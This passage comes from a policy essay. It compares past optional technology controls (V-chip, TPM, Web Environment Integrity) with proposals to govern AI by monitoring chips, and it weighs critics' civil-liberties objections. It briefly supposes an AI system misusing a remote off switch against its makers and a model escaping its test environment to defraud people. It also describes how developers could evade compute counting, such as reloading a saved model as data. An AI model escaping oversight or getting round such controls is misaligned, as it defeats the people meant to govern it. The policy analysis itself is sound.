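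The Intel case is probably the clearest success for consumer protest among the five, but Intel did not badly need what it gave up. The protest also succeeded before many websites had come to depend on the serial number, so users lost little by keeping it off.

### The V-chip

Edward Markey, one of the members of Congress who urged Intel to reconsider, was also the House author of the V-chip provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The provision made a chip compulsory in American televisions to help parents control what their children watched. Broadcasters send a rating code with each programme. A parent enters a password and chooses which ratings are acceptable, and the television blocks everything else. The Congressional Research Service (2007) described parents' use of the chip as "entirely optional".

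Manufacturers have had to include a V-chip in nearly all new televisions since January 2000. Someone buying a new television could hardly avoid owning the chip, but it blocked nothing until a parent set it up.

Few parents used the V-chip. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) found that 40 per cent of parents had a television with the chip, but only 7 per cent of all parents had ever used it. Of those who had the chip, 17 per cent had used it to block programmes, 30 per cent had decided not to use it, and 53 per cent did not know they had it, so they hadn't really made a choice. Even among those who knew, only 36 per cent had used it. The survey took place a year and a half after the requirement took full effect, and use had grown to 15 per cent of all parents in Kaiser's 2004 survey.

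These figures suggest that the V-chip did little to restrict freedom or to change what children watched. An unused V-chip did not affect the television, so parents who had never heard of it lost nothing. Not knowing about a chip would matter much more if it reported its location unless the owner turned that function off.

Thirty years after the law passed, parents could still choose not to use the V-chip. One reason may be that the chip gives outsiders so little power. It sends no information back to broadcasters, so they cannot tell whether a household uses it or treat that household differently.

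Whoever sets the ratings influences what the V-chip blocks. The television industry created the ratings, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) accepted them in 1998 as a voluntary system. On 22 April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether children's programmes with "gender identity themes" should have different ratings or carry warnings. Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the FCC of using the V-chip law to put pressure on the ratings system. In his letter to the agency, Markey (2026) said Congress had made clear that the FCC could not require anyone to adopt a rating system it recommended. The FCC noted that media companies made up half of the 16 members of the board that oversees the ratings. In mid-2026 Cord Cutters News reported, in *The FCC is Reviewing TV Ratings and How Children's Programs are Rated*, that the FCC had announced no decision and would probably do no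 more than make recommendations. So far this is a dispute over possible function creep (the spread of a tool beyond its original purpose), and parents can still choose not to use the chip.

### Trusted computing and the owner override

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component in a personal computer. It stores secret keys and records hashes of the software that loads when the computer starts. It can also sign those records so that someone elsewhere can check them, which makes it an early and widespread means of attestation. An alliance that included Intel, Microsoft and IBM began developing the standard in 1999. Its members wanted to protect keys from thieves and detect tampering, and said that owners would decide whether to turn the module on.

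The critics accepted that computers needed better security. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the basic rationale was correct, because an ordinary PC had no safe place to keep a key. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he objected that the leading proposals also let other companies enforce policies on a computer against its owner's wishes.

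Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, had made a similar objection in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, which called the technology "treacherous computing". He feared that computers would obey software and media companies instead of their owners, and that people might lose access to their own documents. In a widely read FAQ, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, agreed that people could turn the module off, but said that programs and files that depended on it might then stop working. People could end up needing the module, just as many needed Microsoft Word because their colleagues sent them Word files.

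Schoen made much the same point in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), a response to Intel's policy for a related technology. He wrote that such systems could reduce owners' choice "even when deployed on an opt-in basis". For example, when a website accepts only one browser, users of other browsers can usually get in by having their browser identify itself as the approved one. If the site required a signed statement from the computer's hardware, this would no longer work, and they would have to switch browsers or stay out. The EFF (2004) also saw a threat to competition, since a company could use the same method to shut out rival products.

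Schoen's remedy was the owner override, which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) described while he was still developing it. An owner who was physically at the computer could make it sign any statement, even a false one. Software could not use the override remotely, so an intruder who altered the system could not hide the change. A bank could still learn that malicious software had infected a customer's computer. But it could not rule out that the customer had deliberately changed the software, so it could not use attestation to dictate which programs customers ran. An employer would usually own its office computers, so it could still check them.

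Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in *Fixing Trusted Computing* (Freedom to Tinker, 2003) that the override would largely prevent the loss of control while keeping most of the security benefits. A reader commenting on the post pointed to a critique on the blog Unlimited Freedom. The blog's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) congratulated the EFF on a relatively balanced position.

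The main argument against the override is that it defeats attestation whenever the owner is the person under suspicion. Players of an online game may want proof that their opponents are not running cheating software, and someone who sends confidential data to a stranger's computer may want proof that the stranger cannot copy it. An owner who can sign a false statement cannot provide that proof. This is true even of honest owners, because others have no more reason to believe them than to believe a cheat.

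I doubt a better design could avoid this conflict, because the override protects owners by making their statements unreliable to others. An AI company could use chips with the override to learn whether someone had broken into them, but a regulator could not use them to learn whether the company itself was breaking the rules.

The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, did not adopt the override, but for years the worst predictions did not come true. In 2015, Stallman added a note to his essay concluding that the modules in PCs were not dangerous, because companies had failed to use remote attestation to control copies of films and music. By 2022 he had reversed that judgement because the newer TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation.

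Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0. Microsoft made this a requirement for security reasons, including to protect encryption keys and sign-in credentials. People can still run another operating system, and some have installed Windows 11 on older machines, but Microsoft does not guarantee updates for computers that don't meet its requirements. It ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, which made keeping it less attractive.

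A computer can have a TPM without sending attestations to strangers, and Windows uses the module mostly for tasks inside the computer. But other companies could now expect their customers to have one. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring an active TPM 2.0 from people who played *Valorant* on Windows 11, to combat cheating. Anderson was therefore right that refusing the module could put people at a disadvantage even if no law required it. This took almost twenty years, though, and the widespread censorship and loss of documents that he and Stallman feared did not follow.

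### Web Environment Integrity and the holdback

In 2023 engineers at Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way to bring attestation to websites. The proposal was for browser software, but it relied on an attester such as the device's operating system or Google Play. A website would request a token from the browser, the attester would check the device and sign the token, and the website would verify the signature. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating in games with less of the covert tracking that many sites already used for this.

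Nobody would have had to supply a token, but a site could have turned away visitors who did not. To discourage this, the engineers suggested a "holdback". For some randomly selected combinations of device and website, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, the browser would supply no token even though the device could have obtained one. The website could not distinguish these visitors from people who had opted out or whose devices did not support the system, so a site that blocked everyone without a token would also lose some of the customers it wanted. The holdback was meant to stop unravelling, the process by which voluntary disclosure becomes near-universal because people take silence as a bad sign.

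Suppose that 100,000 people visit a shop's website, 90 per cent of them have devices that can supply a token, and the holdback is 10 per cent. The shop receives no token from the 10,000 people whose devices can't supply one, nor from 9,000 of the others, because their browsers withhold it. Almost half of the visitors without a token are therefore ordinary customers whose devices could have supplied one. If 99 per cent of devices could supply a token, the numbers would be 1,000 and 9,900, and these customers would make up about nine in ten of the visitors without one. The holdback would thus best protect people without the technology when there were few of them, which is when a site would otherwise lose the least business by excluding them.

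The holdback would still have left sites some ways to discriminate. An online shop could have let everyone in but given visitors without a token more puzzles to solve, or used other information about their browsers to guess who had been held back. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the whole proposal and thought the holdback was unlikely to work. It also worried that attempts to detect non-human traffic would obstruct search engines, archiving and tools for disabled people.

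The holdback also weakened security. A bot without a token could pass for one of the held-back visitors, so sites could not rely on tokens to keep bots out. Google's engineers acknowledged that some important uses needed an answer every time, and they had not decided whether to include the holdback. Schoen had faced much the same conflict with the owner override, although the holdback only withheld true statements and never produced false ones.

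Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023, before anyone could test the holdback at scale. It said only that it had heard the feedback, which was largely hostile and included objections from Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. Google instead planned a narrower system for web content and media embedded in Android apps.

### What five cases can show

| Case | What its backers promised | In what sense it was optional | What happened |
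|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Strong encryption that police could open with a court order | People could buy another product, but escrow was automatic in Clipper devices | Few sales; the government abandoned escrow by the end of the decade |
| V-chip, 1996 | Parental control over television | Compulsory in nearly all new sets; parents could leave it unused | Low use; still optional for parents |
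| Intel serial number, 1999 | Safer online shopping and less piracy | Users could turn it off, and after protests the default was off | Intel left it out of its next chip |
| Trusted Platform Module, from 1999 | Safer keys and detection of tampering | Owners could leave it off | Windows 11 officially requires it |
| Web Environment Integrity, 2023 | Less fraud and fewer bots | Users could withhold a token, with a possible holdback to protect them | Google dropped it before launch |

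Five cases are far too few to estimate how often an optional control becomes compulsory. They are also famous mainly because people fought over them, so they exclude functions that stayed harmless or became compulsory with little notice. Three of the five failed or were withdrawn early, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed optional if they had succeeded.

These cases can still be used to test sweeping claims. The V-chip shows that an optional control does not always become compulsory, and the TPM shows that a control can stop being optional even when no law requires it. Congress never passed a mandate for Clipper, but the chip's opponents can point to officials who wanted one.

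The comparison with AI chips is looser. Intel and Google had to worry about millions of ordinary users, and AT&T needed customers who would pay over $1,000 for a telephone device. Most AI chips go to a much smaller number of companies. These companies have more bargaining power than a household, but they may also accept a control if it helps them get chips or export licences. People who use the companies' services don't buy the chips, so they could not boycott them directly.

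## The first proposals to govern AI through chips and the first objections, 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. The restrictions applied at the point of sale, so once a chip had left the country, officials had few ways to learn whether the buyer had resold it or what the new owner was training on it. Meanwhile, some researchers were arguing that rules for dangerous AI models should apply during training, and that the chips could be used to check whether companies complied. Three papers from 2023 and early 2024 made most of the safety arguments for this approach, and critics responded almost immediately.

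### Inspecting a training run afterwards

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could be confident that nobody was using a large number of AI chips to train a model against the rules, either at home or in a country that had signed an agreement. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The scheme has three parts:

1. Firmware in each AI chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights of the model in its memory and keeps a hash of it. The hash works as a fingerprint and does not disclose the weights.
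2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the settings. Inspectors select some chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for the run that explains them. They then repeat parts of that run to see whether the same weights come out.
3. Officials track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips this advanced.

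Because the record covers data and settings, inspectors could use it to check compliance with many kinds of rules, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain training data.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has 100,000 tracked chips, and a company secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run that leaves a fingerprint on each. Checking about 300 chips would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those used in the run. If the company needed only ten chips, inspectors would have to check about 26,000 for the same chance, which is impractical. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, most small users would not be inspected, but a government that wanted to catch ten-chip runs would have to inspect far more people.

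Shavit also had a principled reason for leaving out personal devices. Enforcing the rules on every chip would mean policing how individuals use their own computers, which the paper calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Inspectors would arrive after the training, so the scheme would expose and deter forbidden runs but would not block them. It would prevent harm only if inspections were frequent enough to find a model before its developer released it or lost control of it. The scheme also lacked a secure and efficient way to check the training. Developers would not want to hand their data and weights to a foreign inspector, and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether a rule was kept were far too slow for models of this size. Shavit suggested repeating the training on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trusted, and left secure and efficient methods to future research.

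### Controls in exported chips

CNAS approached the subject from export policy. *Secure, Governable Chips* argued in January 2024 that the restrictions on sales to China were hard to enforce, since smuggling had already begun, and had to be very broad to work at all. Broad restrictions reduced American firms' sales and encouraged foreign customers to look for suppliers elsewhere. A chip that could prove how much computation a training run had used, or that stopped working without a valid licence, would let the government target particular users and uses, and so allow some exports that it would otherwise forbid. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, explored a similar exemption that month.

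CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. The Clinton administration had offered software companies much the same bargain over key recovery in 1996. But key recovery gave police the means to read private messages, while CNAS rejected secret monitoring and back doors and wanted users to prove specific facts without disclosing sensitive data. CNAS also recommended a public prize for anyone who found a security flaw in existing AI chips.

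The third paper, by Sastry and colleagues, surveys options, and its 19 authors disagreed considerably about which would be desirable. Some would only give officials information, such as reports from cloud companies on customers who train very large models, or an international registry of who owns each AI chip. The most drastic would let a large training run start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. This could stop a reckless developer from acting alone. Sastry and colleagues point out that it would also give every signatory a veto over technical progress, and that vetoes meant to protect people have often blocked useful things.

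Governments usually prefer to penalize harm after it happens. O'Gara and colleagues and Sastry and colleagues would have them act beforehand only where the harm could be too great for later penalties to suffice. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious work to make chips secure enough, and thought that the need for chip controls might become acute within several years. A government that waited for proof of danger would therefore have no controls ready when the proof came. But this argument applies to any danger that someone can plausibly describe, and buyers would have to accept the controls before anyone knows whether they are necessary.

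### Dangers that supporters concede

Some of the harshest warnings about these proposals come from the people who made them. Sastry and colleagues write that governments could use compute governance (their term for regulating AI through computing power) to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. People now use computers in almost every part of life, so records of what they compute may reveal their health or politics.

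Leaks of commercial information are another danger, and they could damage safety as well as profits. Leading AI companies increasingly keep secret how much computing power it took to build their models. If a regulator collected that information and it leaked, competitors and hostile governments would learn how much they would need to invest to catch up. Leaked details of data centres would also help anyone planning to break into them.

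On concentrated power, the survey cites the same worries that critics had raised the year before, including that companies could capture the regulator and turn it against their rivals. The authors also worry that human attackers, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might misuse a remote off switch. They consider such switches justifiable, if at all, only where the expected harm is extremely high. They note that chip suppliers and cloud companies already have a good deal of power over who can compute and do not seem to have used it for political ends. That record is mildly reassuring about the companies, but it is weak evidence of how a government would use a power designed to deny people computing.

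### Six safeguards

To limit these dangers, Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware, small-scale AI computing and chips unrelated to AI. They modelled this on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which planned identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They estimated that such a run would cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or an individual could afford. But their own assumptions, an H100 running at 30 per cent of its top speed and costing about $5.60 an hour, give a cost of roughly $520 million. The lower figure fits OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about a fifth as much computation. At either price, the rule would have affected only large companies at first, but the same computation gets cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers.

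Privacy-preserving methods are the second safeguard. Officials should collect as little information as possible and restrict who sees it. Identity checks, for instance, could rely on the type and number of chips a customer rents, which the cloud company already knows. With better technology, a regulator might receive only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules.

The third safeguard limits controls on computing to risks for which penalties after the fact would be inadequate. This would presumably exclude ordinary fraud and include a pandemic, but many cases lie in between, and the survey does not say who would decide them.

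Regulators should also review their thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year. American law already requires a similar review, every two years, of the official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Reviewers can remove chips that have become common, but they can just as easily add new ones. Critics of function creep would want to know which happens more often.

The fifth safeguard is a set of legal limits, preferably in a statute. A law could restrict which controls officials use, whom they apply them to and what information they demand. People affected could challenge decisions in court, and inspectors and consumer advocates inside the agency could monitor it. This safeguard matters most for freedom as non-domination, because it gives someone other than the regulator the power to reject its decisions.

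If regulators leave small-scale computing alone, dangerous abilities will eventually reach hardware that nobody controls. Sastry and colleagues therefore want society to use its large, regulated computers to develop defences before that happens, in effect accepting that controls on chips can only delay it.

Chipmakers could build the first two safeguards partly into the hardware, by leaving the function out of gaming cards or by making a chip that can answer only yes or no. The other safeguards depend on legislatures and agencies, and a later government could repeal them while the chips remained in place.

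### Function creep, ownership and American dominance

Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, wrote in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024) that the objections to on-chip controls would remain even if the controls were secure and protected personal data.

The first objection is function creep. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that can monitor and shut down computing for safety reasons could use that power against any activity it finds inconvenient, including the business of a company that competes with firms it favours.

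Supporters can reply that a law can name the permitted purposes, and that the V-chip has remained a tool for parents for thirty years. The strength of this reply depends on the control. A government cannot make a chip read files if the chip can only measure its distance from a server. A licence is much easier to redirect, since the issuer can refuse it for any reason and the chip will still stop. Vipra's warning is therefore most persuasive about licences and kill switches.

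The second objection concerns ownership. Sellers of films and software have used digital locks to tie customers to one supplier and to control products after the sale. Vipra argues that temporary licences for chips could let the chip designer or the American government decide what a company or university may train. One answer is that a restricted chip gives more options to a foreign buyer who might otherwise get no chip at all. This answer does not apply to buyers who could otherwise have had an ordinary chip, and these would include American buyers if a rule covered all data-centre chips.

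Vipra also objects to American dominance. Every advanced AI chip depends on American technology at some stage, so the United States could impose controls on the whole world by making them a condition of export. It could still make unmonitored chips for itself, or know of a hidden way into other countries' chips, and those countries would have no way to check.

CNAS had suggested that chips could widen the range of possible treaties by giving both sides a trustworthy way to verify them. Vipra replies that trust has to come before such agreements. That may be too strong, since rivals that distrust each other sometimes agree to inspections, and nuclear experts have developed equipment that confirms what a treaty requires about a warhead without revealing the rest. Still, the nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because international nuclear inspectors, as Ansari notes, work with the consent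 of the states they visit and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad.

Finally, controls might fail by encouraging countries to develop alternative chips. The more valuable AI is, the more reason China has to build its own chips, and the European Union and India are also investing in open chip designs to rely less on foreign suppliers. Vipra predicts that the controls would fail at their original purpose while giving governments and companies more power over everyone who still used the chips.

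### A mandated vulnerability

A year later Dean Ball came to a similar view from a different political starting point. Ball later became the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He thinks AI needs some rules. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) even sees an attraction in chips that could detect malicious use, because they would relieve companies that publish their models' weights of the impossible duty of monitoring what people do with them.

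Ball argues that a chip that examined its user's computations would be at the very least "a government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a back door for watching all AI computing. He cites the recent break-in at American telephone companies by hackers linked to China, who got in partly through access that the law requires for police wiretaps. The example is a good one because foreign spies used this access even though it was legal, had a court process and served a widely accepted purpose.

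Ball's argument is very strong against chips that inspect what people compute, but it applies less well to milder controls. A wiretap system exists to deliver the content of conversations, so an intruder who reaches it gets the conversations. An intruder who took over a location check would learn roughly where some chips were. With a stolen licence key, an intruder could stop chips or start forbidden ones, which might be disastrous for a hospital's computers but would not expose patients' records. Extending the argument to these controls would require a separate account of what an intruder could do with them.

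Ball also expects monitoring to create a kind of underground market, because people can already run quite capable models on their own computers. Supporters might answer that they never meant to regulate those computers, and that a company training one of the largest models can't easily move the work onto them. That answer holds for rules on the largest training runs, but not for monitoring malicious use, the purpose Ball has in mind, because a criminal may need only a small model.

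Export controls also show how a narrow rule can spread and later shrink. Officials first described them as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. As buyers found ways around the controls, the government extended them, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework for regulating sales of advanced AI chips worldwide. This expansion supports Vipra's fear better than the example of facial recognition does, because it concerns the same chips and the same agency. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

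Ball proposes a voluntary alternative in which AI developers could submit to private inspectors authorised by the government. In return, victims could not sue them when customers misused their models. Developers that stayed out could still operate, but they would remain open to such lawsuits. Ball also supports faster building permits for data centres that meet strict security standards.

### Openness and concentrated power

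Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had answered Shavit by name within a few months. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compared an AI model to a computer or a pen, a general tool whose maker cannot guarantee that it won't be misused. If regulators insisted on a guarantee, he argued, the public would get only a restricted service while the company's staff kept the full model, and the staff's advantage over everyone else would grow as AI became more powerful. People who wanted power would then try to steal the model, join the company or take over the licensing board.

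Howard thought rules on chips could not avoid this by sparing home computers. Gaming cards can train models too, and volunteers could link theirs over the internet, so effective control would have to cover the machines that Shavit had refused to police. In his view, governments should punish harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and strengthen that infrastructure. Securing every machine that can print DNA, for example, would be a large job but much less intrusive than restricting all the world's computers.

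The argument about home computers works only if control has to be complete to be useful. Supporters only need the most capable models to stay out of reach of volunteers with gaming cards, which has been true so far. A rule could then delay the spread of a new danger even without stopping it.

Howard wants to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating its development. He reasons that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. Ball shares much of Howard's dislike of central control but doubts this argument for two reasons. A model might escape from its test environment and start defrauding people before its developer had released it. And if criminals with AI could commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police could not deal with them one at a time. Howard and Sastry et al. agree that anyone can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Howard concludes that restrictions will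 fail and leave only the ruthless with full access, but Sastry et al. conclude that officials have to act earlier, while the model still depends on chips they can find.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had already written about concentrated power in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), arguing from the history of technology that the people who control a technology are a greater risk than the technology itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would make society more resilient to misuse and avoid limiting who may have powerful AI. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few providers, so that a single failure can do widespread damage.

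Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to have time to adapt, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own evaluation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If useful AI takes decades to spread through medicine, the need to make rules before any harm occurs is less urgent. But hospitals are slow because they have to protect patients. Attackers have no such duty and can use a tool that fails most of the time, so evidence about careful institutions is a poor guide to how quickly attackers will adopt AI.

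It is also unclear whether chip controls would concentrate power more than having no controls would. Most organisations already cannot afford to train the largest models, and controls could check the few companies that can. Whether they would depends on who influences the regulator. Howard expects the big AI companies to capture it. Ball observes that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He worries more about professions such as law and medicine, which could use a central regulator to slow AI that threatens their incomes.

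### Harm to innovation and harm to liberty

A hardware control can harm either innovation or civil liberties without harming the other, though critics often present the two harms as one complaint. For example, a chip that secretly copied every prompt to a police archive might not slow research at all, while a long wait for a training licence could cost a company a lot of money without anybody reading a customer's files.

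The argument about innovation rests mostly on general experience. Digital technology has grown quickly partly because people could write and run programs without asking permission. Sastry and colleagues mention an estimate that the digital economy makes up 10 per cent of American output, but that figure doesn't show how much of this output would be lost by controlling a few very large training runs. Vipra cites a software executive's view that computer hardware improved faster than software because it was freer, but this is one man's judgement about a different industry. Nobody had measured the effect of hardware controls on AI research, since no country had put a licence or a meter into AI chips on any scale when these authors wrote.

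Engineers estimate that in one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100, though he suspects that proper protection against tampering would need more space. In another design, a separate processor would check all traffic into and out of the chip, but no one has published how much that would slow the chip down.

Controls inside chips could also have positive economic effects. If they persuaded a government to permit sales that it would otherwise ban, manufacturers would earn more and foreign researchers would have better equipment. However, Ansari reports a game-theoretic model in which very strict export rules speed up the rival country's own chip industry. China has invested heavily in its chip industry since 2022, but it did so after being refused chips, which is only indirect evidence of what buyers would do if offered chips with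 controls.

The evidence for harm to liberty consists of precedents. The wiretap break-in shows that outsiders can exploit access created for the state, and the history of export controls shows that the scope of a rule can grow quickly. Neither precedent shows how often an AI chip control would lead to abuse. Not knowing this matters more under Carter and Kramer's account of freedom than under Pettit's, which counts any unchecked power as a loss of freedom.

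### Which assumptions have held

The proposals of 2023 and early 2024 described an industry and a legal situation that have since changed in several respects.

| Assumption | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only a few firms can make leading AI chips | Broadly true, though experts disagree about how far behind China is |
| The most capable models need thousands of closely connected chips | Less secure; start-ups have trained much smaller models across continents |
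| Regulators can leave gaming hardware alone | Still workable, as long as the previous assumption holds |
| The amount of computation in training is a fair guide to danger | Weaker, because developers can now get similar abilities with less |
| Attestation will work across many chips | Partly achieved, for several linked chips |
| Chipmakers can secure the controls against the chip's owner in 18 months to four years | Not shown |
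| American reporting rules will provide a legal base | President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025; the EU still applies a threshold of 10²⁵ operations |

Howard was more accurate than his opponents about training over the internet. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training technically infeasible. Within a year, a start-up had trained a model, INTELLECT-1, on machines that synchronised only about once every 38 minutes, which would make a run harder to recognise from its network traffic. However, the machines used data-centre chips, so the experiment did not confirm Howard's prediction about gamers. Ansari considers it unclear whether the method can keep up with the leading models.

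The engineering has moved more slowly than supporters hoped. CNAS's estimate depended on a serious effort by leading firms, and in April 2026 Ansari still cited an assessment that on-chip controls had no working prototypes. He reports that even with a finished design, replacing enough old chips with new ones would take about four more years. If firms had begun that month, the controls would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, China or another country might make advanced chips without them. A location check in software avoids this delay because it needs no new chip.

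## Designs that check a rule without reading the user's work, 2024 to 2025

Before Ball published his warning about a government-mandated vulnerability, some engineers had proposed a way to avoid it. In their approach, usually called flexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees"), a sealed device beside the AI chip would examine the user's computations, and only the result of the check would leave the building. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the British research funding agency ARIA, developed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) set out a first design, and three longer papers followed in 2025.

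### A second processor in a sealed box

The first of the 2025 papers, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes the design in general terms:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a small second processor, the "guarantee processor".
2. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the second processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state.
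3. The second processor keeps signed "receipts" of which data the chip processed and how. The receipts travel with the results to other chips working on the same job.
4. Software on the second processor compares the receipts with a rule, such as a ceiling on the computation that goes into one model.
5. The processor signs a short claim that the owner can pass to a regulator. If someone has configured it to enforce the rule, it can instead block the operation that would break it.

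If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. In some versions it also blows thousands of microscopic fuses, which destroys the chip.

The processor reads the user's work, but no person or agency has to receive what it reads. It can reduce a full account of a training run to the number of operations used, and then report only that this number was below the limit. In the 2024 design, no information leaves without the owner's permission and review, and the chips could run without an internet connection.

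The same method could let a regulator test a model that the developer wants to keep secret. The developer supplies the model and the regulator supplies the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed processor can open them, and each side learns only the result. Engineers have built a prototype on existing security hardware. Proving that a company has trained no model above the limit is harder, because the company would need receipts that account for its data centre's full capacity, including the hours when chips stood idle.

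### Counting a training run

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) shows how the processors could count the computation in a run that spreads over many chips. A simple running total would count some operations twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the combined result back. B's total is 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 in total.

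Each processor therefore keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that has contributed, and sends the whole list with its results. A processor that receives a list compares it with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. A then has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which is correct. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

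A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as "data" for a new run that starts from zero. One remedy is to have an auditor inspect samples of the incoming data and vouch for the rest, but this gives up some of the privacy that the design was meant to protect. Another is to delay large amounts of outside data, though this also slows down honest developers. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that building up to 10²⁷ in successive runs would take at least 30 months.

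### When a yes or no is not enough

Many of the things a regulator cares about have no measure as simple as a count of operations. A chip searching a program for security holes does the same work whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. And no one can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to check. In such cases, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a regulator's representative might study the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they could remember.

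This is a considerable retreat from the original idea. Dalrymple had imagined chips that enforced agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need reports from them or even know who owned them. By 2025 he and his co-authors thought this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because nobody could justify relying completely on seals and software that had never been widely used. Inspectors would have to visit occasionally, which would require a register of owners and locations.

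The processor would also keep records, and Petrie and Aarne specify enough memory for months of logs. They mention that the logs could stay on the device, like those in an aircraft's flight recorder, and be opened only after an incident, or that regulators could get access after a delay. A log discloses nothing while it is sealed, but keeping one creates a record that a court or a later government could demand.

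Publishing the design is meant to address the fear of back doors. Outside experts could study it, and owners could build the firmware themselves from the published code. They would still need to know that the factory had followed the design. The third 2025 paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Aarne and Petrie accept that a weakness can hide in a published design, and mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA planted flaws in two American encryption standards. The AI chip's own design would probably remain a trade secret, so the second processor might have to repeat random parts of the chip's calculations to check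 that the chip was reporting them accurately.

### Who may change the rules

The "flexible" in the name refers to rules that can change after the chips are in use. The processor accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. The design does not specify who these parties are. They could be the owner alone, a government or a group of states. Minor changes could need fewer signatures than major ones. An update can also change the list of signatories or the number required for the next update.

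Owners could avoid a new rule by never installing it. To prevent this, the processor could refuse to run the chip unless it received a licence or update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The designers recognised that owners would then have to accept whatever rules came next. Their main answer is a baseline that owners could always fall back on, such as unrestricted use of the chip in small clusters, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". It comes closer than anything else in the design to a right that no later government could withdraw. But owners could also keep using a baseline with a security hole, so a mistake there might be permanent. The baseline would also have to permit enough use to protect owners, but not so much that it undermined the rules.

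Dalrymple had also wanted a permanent layer of firmware that would reject any update requiring chips to report to the authorities. The 2025 papers describe this as infeasible for now, because it would need exact definitions of terms like "back door" that covered every future case. They add that the people who set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves anyway.

### How much a government would gain

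O'Gara and colleagues, whose study grew out of a workshop in August 2024, want large-scale computing to preserve privacy and to be governable, verifiable and secure. They warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and they want rules on who may see the information and how it may be used. Like CNAS, they hope that better information about chips would reduce the need for broad export bans, but they also envisage deactivating chips found in a forbidden country, which would require control over the chips as well as information about them.

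James Petrie worked on that study and on all the flexHEG papers, which argue that the mechanism would add little to what governments can already do. According to the 2024 report, a determined government could restrict sales of AI chips to licensed cloud companies and order them to monitor their customers. Chips that enforced a few agreed rules locally might be less intrusive. Aarne and Petrie add that if AI comes to look as dangerous as nuclear weapons, powerful states will impose some kind of oversight in any case.

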